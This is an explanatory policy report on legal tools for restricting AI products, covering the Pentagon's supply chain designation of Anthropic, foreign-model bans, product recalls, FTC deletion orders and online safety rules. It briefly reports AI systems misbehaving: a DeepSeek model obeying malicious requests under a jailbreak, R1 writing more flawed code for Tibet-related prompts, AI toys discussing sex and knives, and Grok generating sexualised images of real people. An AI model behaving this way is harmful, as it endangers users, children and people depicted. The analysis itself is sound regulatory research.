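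| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more widely |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

Sections 4713 and 3252 both require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Under section 4713, the company has 60 days to go to court, according to Lawfare. Section 3252 limits court review if the Pentagon restricts disclosure of its decision, though another Lawfare article sets out several ways around that limit.

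An exclusion can affect companies that never sell to the government directly. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) explains that under the section 3252 rules the Pentagon can direct contractors to drop a source or can refuse to approve a subcontract. A firm writing intelligence software for the Pentagon might therefore have to replace the model used in that software.

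Bans on government devices are simpler, because a government can decide what its staff install without finding that a supplier plans sabotage. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices. Australia and Taiwan banned it across their governments, and several South Korean ministries blocked it. In December 2025 the annual US defence law required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The public in all these places could still use DeepSeek, unless a separate data protection order stopped the company from serving them.

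### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

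In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. It kept the one on autonomous warfare because it believed Claude couldn't yet conduct it reliably, and the one on surveillance because it believed existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

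As well as threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth warned Anthropic in February 2026 that he might name it a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused his terms on 26 February. The next day, after President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, relying on both sections 3252 and 4713.

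The justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record connect the executive's questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

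Anthropic showed in the lawsuit that once Claude is on Pentagon systems, the company can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask. That answered the fear of a remote shutdown, so the government relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. This is possible in principle, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

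### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the exclusion in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had stated that no milder measure would work, but the record did not show that anyone had examined one. The risk assessment also came from the wrong official.

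Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond first. Her strongest evidence included an email about a new contract that Michael sent to Amodei two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the section 4713 designation on 8 April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

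The majority held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product, even with "noble intentions". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not change the majority's view, because the Pentagon would need new versions. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, since Anthropic had later replied to the evidence and lost.

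The two rulings are compatible as readings of the statutes. The government had told the appeals court that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin on section 3252. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin's account explains more of the evidence, because an official who sincerely feared sabotage by Anthropic would have had little reason to keep negotiating with the company.

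The meaning of "manipulate" is a closer question. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that the terms listed with it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limit it to deceptive and subversive acts. The majority can point to "extract data", which doesn't imply deception or subversion, and to the words "any person". But Congress would have had little reason to include "maliciously" if any change the Pentagon disliked were enough.

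The majority's reading could weaken safeguards at other developers. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could be deemed a supply chain risk for refusing to remove a restriction. The trade association CCIA filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision a "troubling precedent" for defence contractors.

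Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether a vital tool will work. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the section 4713 designation remained in force.

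### What the ban did to Anthropic's other business

The exclusion did not stop Anthropic from releasing models. In April, while the section 4713 designation was in force, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. The company released Fable 5 to the public in June. The export order that took Fable 5 offline three days later relied on a different law.

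But the ban did lead more than 100 businesses to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Lin's order of 26 March limited the damage, so nobody can check that estimate against actual losses.

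The section 3252 designation was legally much narrower than customers feared. The Justice Department told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a Pentagon system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Many companies will still want to avoid the risk. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

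Hegseth's announcement of 27 February could have done far more harm than the formal designation. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. To comply with the ban on "commercial activity" with Anthropic, Amazon would have had to give up one of these customers. Without enough computing power, Anthropic could not have served a hosted model to anyone, so the purchasing ban would have become almost a market ban. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised this part of the announcement.

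### How the Commerce Department bans a foreign product

A formal market ban usually starts with Executive Order 13873 of May 2019 and the rules that implement it, 15 C.F.R. part 791. They let the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information and communications technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. China and Russia are listed adversaries. Commerce couldn't use these rules against an American developer such as Anthropic.

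A case against one company has four steps:

1. Another agency refers the matter to BIS, or BIS starts a review itself.
2. After consulting other agencies, BIS makes an initial determination that the product poses an undue or unacceptable risk, and explains why.
3. The company has 30 days to dispute the findings or offer safeguards.
4. After a second consultation, Commerce makes a final determination to permit the dealings, permit them on conditions or prohibit them. The rules set a target of 180 days, which Commerce can extend.

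Kaspersky was the first company banned under these rules. BIS opened its case in 2021 and issued the final determination on 20 June 2024. It found that the Russian government could force the company to cooperate, and that its antivirus software had deep enough access to a computer to copy files, install malicious code or withhold protection. Kaspersky offered safeguards, including outside checks, but BIS decided they wouldn't remove the risk.

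The ban took effect in stages. Kaspersky could not sign new American customers from 20 July 2024, and from 29 September it could no longer send updates to existing ones. BIS did not penalise people who kept the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Before the deadline, Kaspersky used its update system to replace its program on many American computers with a different product, UltraAV, so the effect of the ban was close to a recall.

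BIS can also ban a whole class of products by regulation, as it did in January 2025 for certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware in connected cars. With a similar rule for Chinese chatbots, BIS would not have to investigate each company separately.

Part 791 has a significant weakness against AI models. It draws its authority from the emergency economic powers, so a developer could invoke the Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials and helped defeat the 2020 TikTok restrictions. A chatbot that writes essays has a much stronger claim to that exemption than antivirus software had.

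### The TikTok law

Congress avoided this problem in April 2024 by passing a separate statute, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It prohibits app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating a covered app unless its owner sells it. The maximum penalty for most violations is $5,000 for each American user affected, or $5 billion for an app with a million users, so Apple or Google would be very unlikely to risk a violation.

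On 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act as applied to TikTok. The Court assumed that the Act burdened free speech, but accepted it as a reasonable way to stop China collecting data on 170 million American users. It did not base its decision on the government's other argument, that China might secretly manipulate what people saw.

President Trump then postponed enforcement for a year. In January 2026 TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, completed a deal that moved the American app to a new company, in which ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%. The ban was valid but kept TikTok off the market only briefly, because the president preferred a sale.

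The Act names ByteDance, so it can apply to the company's AI apps without a new finding. It covers another company's app only if the app has more than a million monthly users and lets users create content that others can view. A chatbot that answers questions in private probably doesn't qualify, though one with group chats or a public gallery might. The president must give public notice and report to Congress at least 30 days before making a determination, and the owner then has 270 days to sell. The developer would probably have replaced the model that caused the concern by the end of those ten months.

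### What these tools could do to DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen

A ban's effect depends heavily on where the model runs. DeepSeek's own app and API send users' prompts to servers in China. When an American cloud company downloads the weights and runs them in Virginia, the prompts can stay in the United States.

| Tool | The company's app | Its hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-device ban | Removes it from official phones | Agencies can block it on their networks | Depends on whether the ban covers the model or only the app |
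| Purchasing exclusion | Stops agencies and some contractors using it | The same | Can cover a contractor's product built on the model |
| Part 791 | Can end downloads and updates | Can forbid American dealings with it | Broad on paper, but hard to enforce and open to a Berman challenge |
| TikTok law | Can remove it from app stores if users share content | Can stop American companies hosting a covered app | Probably none, because a file of weights is not an app |

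Part 791 defines a transaction broadly enough to include installing and using technology, and the developer's copyright in the weights might count as the foreign interest that the emergency powers require. Commerce could therefore try to forbid American businesses from running Qwen on their own servers.

The Kaspersky precedent would be much less useful for a model that people can download. Cutting off updates eventually disables antivirus software, but a downloaded model keeps working as well as it did on the first day, and nobody can reliably recall the copies.

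### Whether to exclude Chinese models

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. The advisory did not ban any models or companies. Distillation isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

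Bills in Congress would go further. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would have the council created by the 2018 Act list AI from foreign adversaries and stop federal agencies from using it, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would ban imports of Chinese AI. As worded, it could expose someone who deliberately downloaded DeepSeek's weights to up to 20 years in prison. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it passes them.

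The case for excluding the apps is strong where users handle sensitive information. Chinese law can require companies to help the state's intelligence services, and people tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their unpublished work. The Supreme Court accepted the same concern about data for TikTok.

There is also some evidence against the models themselves. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Two months later the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the code was for a system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't find proof of a deliberate backdoor. These results come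 from old models, but they show that running weights on an American server doesn't remove every risk.

These risks are a better argument for testing than for a general ban. A bank can check the code a model writes and add its own filters. Banning the weights would also take cheap models away from small companies and universities.

I think governments have good reason to keep the Chinese-hosted services off official devices and out of sensitive contracts. Applying the same restriction to weights running in an American data centre should require evidence about the particular model. A market ban would do little to stop distillation, because a Chinese company can query American models without having American customers. It does need accounts, which the providers of those models are better placed to find and close.

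## Product safety recalls and consumer protection orders

Product safety law applies to dangerous goods whoever makes them, unlike powers to exclude foreign developers, which depend on who controls the company. Authorities use it to remove products from sale every day. The European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026) counts a record 4,671 alerts, more than half of them about cosmetics and toys. Authorities reported 5,794 follow-up measures, including withdrawals and recalls, according to DIY International's *Safety Gate Report 2025* (2026).

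EU authorities can treat a consumer chatbot as a product. US agencies' authority is clear only when the software is part of a physical product, such as a car or a medical device. Both systems are hard to apply to the general-purpose model behind a chatbot.

### When a chatbot is a product in EU law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied since December 2024 and allows companies to sell consumers only safe products. It defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret this as including apps, software and chatbots. They also count mental health as part of safety, so a product shouldn't cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. The guidelines aren't binding, and the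 EU's Court of Justice could interpret the regulation more narrowly.

When authorities assess a product's safety, they must consider its learning functions and any separate item that determines how it works. A talking teddy bear may contain only a microphone, a speaker and a radio chip, while a model on a remote server writes its answers. Authorities must still consider the model's behaviour when deciding whether the bear is safe.

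The Regulation covers products that consumers use as part of a service, but not services themselves. A chatbot app seems to qualify as such a product. API access sold only to other businesses probably doesn't, because consumers never use it directly. The model would then come under the Regulation only through the consumer products built on it.

National authorities get most of their powers from a separate law, the Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019. They can demand technical documents, inspect premises and buy samples under a false identity. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product, make it inoperable, or meet conditions before selling it again. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, they can order the removal of online content about it. If the company ignores that order, they can order internet companies to restrict access to its website or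 app.

### A companion app, from complaint to EU-wide withdrawal

Suppose an Estonian company sells a companion app built on another developer's model. Parents in Finland complain that the app encouraged their 14-year-old daughter to skip meals. The Finnish authority opens test accounts as a teenager, gets similar advice and decides the risk is serious. This investigation has no fixed deadline, but the later steps do.

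| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The authority tells the company that it plans to order a withdrawal |
| 10 | The company's minimum time to reply ends, and the authority issues the order |
| 14 | Finland must have sent an alert through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system |
| 18 | The European Commission must have checked a complete alert and passed it on to the other member states |

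Authorities in the other countries must presume that the app is dangerous, but the Finnish order doesn't remove it from their markets. Each authority has to act itself, unless the company withdraws the app everywhere, as many companies would.

If national measures can't deal with the risk from an app, the European Commission can prohibit or restrict the app throughout the EU. It can also act against a whole category of products, such as companion apps for children, and can do so immediately in urgent cases. Any ban must have an end date, and companies can't export a banned product from the EU unless the Commission allows it.

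A recall under this Regulation aims at "the return of a product", which makes little sense for an app. In practice the company would shut down its servers, offer refunds or supply a corrected version. The correction could be small, such as a filter for conversations about food, and the underlying model would stay in use elsewhere.

Toys have their own EU safety law with a similar procedure, so the Commission's power to impose an EU-wide ban under the general Regulation doesn't apply to them. In 2017 Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, banned a talking, internet-connected doll called My Friend Cayla as a disguised listening device, not for what it said, and told parents to destroy it. In 2025 the agency found 1,266 types of non-compliant equipment on sale online, and the platforms removed the listings after it notified them, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

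### The AI Act's procedure for risky systems

The AI Act has its own recall procedure for AI systems, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Under *Article 79*, as published by the European Commission, a national authority that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or recall the system in its own country and must inform the other member states.

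The other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take suitable action too. If anyone objects, the Commission must decide under Article 81 whether the measure is justified, within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice.

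Article 80 of the EU AI Act covers companies that wrongly classify their system as low-risk to avoid the stricter rules. Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

The procedure has few rules to enforce for now. A recital reproduced by Springlex limits it to high-risk systems, banned practices and breaches of transparency duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as lifts. The Estonian app might break the ban on exploiting a child's age to cause significant harm, but the authority would find it easier to prove that the app is unsafe under the general Regulation.

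Under the same amendment, the AI Office, which now supervises chatbots such as ChatGPT, can order the withdrawal of a chatbot that breaks the Act. For a model, Article 93 only lets it request withdrawal. It can also impose a penalty on a company that disobeys of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or up to about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. National authorities still supervise AI systems in toys and other regulated products, even if the toy maker trained the model.

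### Insecure software and compensation claims

The Cyber Resilience Act lets EU authorities withdraw or recall hardware and software that poses a significant cybersecurity risk. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but the recall powers don't apply until 11 December 2027. The Act covers an app and any functions on the manufacturer's own servers that the app needs to work.

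The Act protects products from attackers, so it would apply if a flaw in a chatbot app let a stranger read users' conversations. A model that can break into other people's computers may itself be secure, so its hacking ability alone wouldn't justify a recall under the Act. A file of weights also may not count as software, because the Act defines software as computer code.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The Directive gives authorities no power to order recalls, but a recall can count as evidence that a product was defective, which gives companies a reason to resist a formal order and offer a quiet fix instead.

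### American recalls and the argument over software

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a company to stop selling a product that creates a substantial risk of injury, and to repair it, replace it or refund buyers. The agency must hold a formal hearing before issuing such an order, so it negotiates most recalls. When a product poses an imminent risk of death or severe injury, the CPSC can go straight to federal court to seek a seizure or a recall.

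The hearings can take years. In July 2021 the CPSC brought a case against Amazon over goods including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound. Amazon argued that it only provided logistics for other sellers. The CPSC issued its final order in January 2025, and Amazon then sued.

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers an "article" sold for consumers' use and its component parts. Software inside a physical product fits that wording. In 2014 Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because waving near one could accidentally silence it. An automatic software update turned the wave feature off. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) could use the same powers against a talking teddy bear whose software put children at risk of injury.

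A chatbot with no device attached is a harder case, because "article" normally suggests a physical object. American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, though the judges suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case over a Character.AI chatbot proceed, but only over the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. Both cases were about compensation, so they don't settle what the CPSC can recall, but they suggest the agency would have a stronger case against a missing age check than against a particular answer.

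Public pressure has done more so far. In November 2026 the consumer group PIRG reported for the second year running that AI toys had discussed sex and told testers where to find knives. NBC News also got a plush cat to describe executions in graphic detail (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). More than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, and Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). A few toys stayed on sale, and eBay had not done the same by 2 December. Neither article mentions a government order. California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

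### Where software recalls are routine

American car makers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of finding a safety defect, and must fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall and defend the order in court. The agency treats software as vehicle equipment, so a recall is often a software update sent over the internet.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" software could let them roll through stop signs or go straight ahead from a turn-only lane. That December it recalled just over two million cars, nearly every Tesla then on American roads, because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla disagreed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's analysis but sent out an update with more warnings and checks.

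Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the Autopilot update had worked, after 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Drivers had to choose to turn on part of the fix and could easily turn it off. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. That total can't show whether the update failed, because Tesla has put more cars on the road and changed the software since 2023. But NHTSA at least has a list of cars, a record of each update and crash reports that manufacturers must file, and no regulator has anything comparable for chatbots.

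The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a medical device recall when there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, though manufacturers usually recall devices voluntarily. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled one version of an iPhone app because it kept crashing and restarting, which drained the battery of the user's insulin pump. The FDA had reports of 224 injuries. Users could fix the problem by installing a newer version.

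The FDA's power over software depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do. A program sold to detect tumours on scans is a medical device, but the general-purpose model it is built on usually isn't, because the model's developer sells it for general use. This is so even if millions of people ask the model about their symptoms.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has made companies destroy models as well as the data used to build them. Its power comes mainly from a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and from a law on children's privacy.

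| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Delete the photos, the face data taken from them and any model built with that face data |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, 2022 | Its diet app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | Delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, and pay $1.5 million |
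| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its shops used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | Delete the images and any models built from them, and stop using face recognition for security for five years |

In the Everalbum and WW cases, the FTC objected to how the company had obtained or kept the data, so even a harmless model could be subject to deletion. Everalbum had 90 days to delete models developed "in whole or in part" with the face data. Applied literally to a frontier model, that wording could require deletion of the whole model because of one unlawful dataset among thousands. Developers can't reliably remove one dataset's influence from finished weights, so the company would have to retrain an earlier version or start again.

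All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have ordered deletion without a company's consent. A frontier developer that stood to lose a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars would probably contest such an order. If the unlawful data had contributed little to the model, the developer would argue that deletion was disproportionate.

The FTC can still order companies to delete AI models, and in 2024 it ordered several data brokers to delete products built on people's location records. But it now seems less willing to burden AI companies. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after the Trump administration told it to review past orders that might hold back AI. That order was about fake reviews and didn't require Rytr to delete a model, so the cancellation is only indirect evidence that the FTC is less willing to order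 deletion. Children's privacy is the most likely ground for a new deletion order, because the FTC has continued to bring those cases.

### The trouble with a model that has thousands of uses

An authority has to identify a defect before it can order a repair. With radio-controlled toys, it can measure whether the signal stays within set limits, as the European Commission (2026) did in tests that 36 of 50 toy vehicles failed. Conversation has no such limit, and whether an answer is defective depends on who it is for. Instructions for lighting a match are a defect in a talking teddy bear but a normal answer to a camper. An authority can judge a toy's answers by its known audience, but a general-purpose model has no single audience to provide that standard.

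Rare failures are also hard to catch. Suppose a toy gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000. An inspector who holds 100 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. If 50,000 children each talk to the toy once a day, about 50 will get dangerous advice each day. If the company changes the model during the test, the results may no longer apply.

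Proving injury is harder still, because a chatbot usually causes physical harm only through what someone decides to do after reading its answer. The CPSC would have to show a risk of death, injury or illness, and a company would blame the user's decision or an existing illness. EU authorities have an easier task because their guidelines include mental health. Neither approach suits the main dangers of frontier models. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, patients are harmed even though the model does what its user wanted. An authority could call this a foreseeable misuse, but it would be stretching a product safety law to prevent crime.

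The company that sells an AI product often didn't make the model in it. In 2025 the Singapore company FoloToy withdrew its $99 Kumma bear after PIRG found that it discussed sexual fetishes and how to light a match. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* notes that the bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o. EU law would treat FoloToy as the manufacturer because it sold the bear under its own name, so a recall order would go to FoloToy or its importer. OpenAI also suspended FoloToy's access to its models, which could disable conversation in every bear at once.

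## Online safety and data protection orders against chatbots and image generators

Regulators can act against a chatbot or image generator under online safety law for what it shows people, or under data protection law for how it uses their personal information. Neither kind of regulator has to prove that a product injured anyone. Data protection regulators have acted faster. An Italian order in 2023 led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for 28 days. Britain and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026 after Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, edited photographs to make people appear undressed. Neither had reached a decision by early December.

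### Why a private chat can fall outside the rules

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) mainly regulates "user-to-user" services, such as social networks, which it defines as internet services where one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. It also covers search services and services that publish pornography.

According to Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator that enforces the Act, a chatbot is entirely outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography.

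Suppose a man uses AI to make a sexualised image of a colleague. The duties on illegal content depend on where he does it.

| What he does | Do the duties on illegal content apply? |
|---|---|
| Asks Grok in a public thread on the social network X, where the image appears as a reply | Yes, to X, because other users can see it |
| Makes the image in a separate chatbot app and keeps it | No, though the app may need age checks if it can make pornography |
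| Makes it in the app, then posts it on X | Yes, to X but not to the app |
| Asks a chatbot to search the web, and it finds an existing image | Yes, to the chatbot, as a search service |

These rules make sense for social networks, where most of the harm comes from other people seeing a post. But a chatbot can do harm without an audience, for example by encouraging a teenager to self-harm. The rules also give providers an odd incentive to remove web search, because a chatbot without it may fall outside the Act.

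### From an investigation to a blocked website

An Ofcom investigation starts with legally binding requests for information. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies challenged some of Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation and lost because they failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome. If Ofcom finds enough evidence of a breach, it sends the company a provisional decision, considers the reply and then makes a final decision. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

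To restrict or block a service, Ofcom has to ask a court for what the law calls business disruption measures. A service restriction order makes payment companies or advertisers stop working with the service, while an access restriction order makes internet providers block it. Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can ask for a block only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably be insufficient.

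Even an interim order is slow to get. Griffiths, Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in a letter to a House of Lords committee (*Online Safety Act*, 2026) that Ofcom needs nearly as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one. Ofcom also can't start the court process once a site has stopped breaking the rules, so a site can block British visitors when Ofcom is close to going to court and let them back in later. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order urgent changes directly.

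Fines have been a weak threat to small foreign companies. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay, since they usually have British assets that Ofcom can pursue.

One of the fined companies, Itai Tech, ran a nudification site, which uses AI to make a clothed person in a photograph look naked. In November 2025 Ofcom fined it £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages. Ofcom had no equivalent charge for the nudification itself.

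### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks including illegal content, harm to minors and to users' mental health, and threats to elections and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

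The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million EU users. Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued three years earlier that the Act's definition of a search engine could cover a chatbot with web access (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). But search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. It is unclear how much the Commission can demand about a long private conversation in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. OpenAI would presumably argue that such a conversation isn't a search.

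The Commission can fine a designated company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order interim measures before it finishes its investigation if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and users face an urgent risk of serious damage. The threat of such measures can be enough to make a company act. In April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to suspend a TikTok feature that paid people to watch videos, and TikTok suspended the feature two days later.

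Blocking a service under the Digital Services Act takes much longer. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers, and the breach must involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The Commission must also give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment before it asks the regulator in the company's home country to go to court. X and OpenAI both run their EU services from Ireland, so their cases would go to an Irish court, which can restrict access for four weeks at a time.

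### Australian rules that reach model-sharing sites

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can order a service to remove intimate images posted without consent, usually within 24 hours. The Federal Court can order a provider to stop running a service if the provider has repeatedly broken the rules on illegal content and the service poses a significant risk to the community.

The Commissioner also enforces industry codes and standards, some of which deal with AI directly. Since December 2024 one standard has covered high-risk AI generators and the sites that distribute models, with fines of up to A$49.5 million (about US$32 million). Codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual content and encouragement of self-harm away from children. In October 2025 the Commissioner sent legal notices to Character.AI and three other companion companies, requiring them to explain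 how they protect children. A company that ignores such a notice risks a fine of up to A$825,000 a day.

The Commissioner secured two changes in November 2025 without going to court. The operator of several nudification sites with about 100,000 Australian visitors a month withdrew the sites from Australia after a formal warning. After talks with the Commissioner, Hugging Face changed its terms so that people who upload models must take steps to prevent misuse for child abuse or terrorist material.

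The change at Hugging Face matters because most online safety rules don't cover published weights. The Australian standard puts a duty on the site that distributes them, so a regulator can press for better safeguards without finding each developer. But the standard covers child abuse, terrorism and similar material, not a model's other capabilities.

### What Grok produced

In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photographs with requests for Grok to undress the person shown. Grok posted the edited images publicly in the thread. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the targets.

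The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats 23,000 as a minimum number of child abuse images, which goes further than the evidence. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, so some may have been legal. Even a much lower figure would be alarming, because people made these images with an ordinary feature of a large social network.

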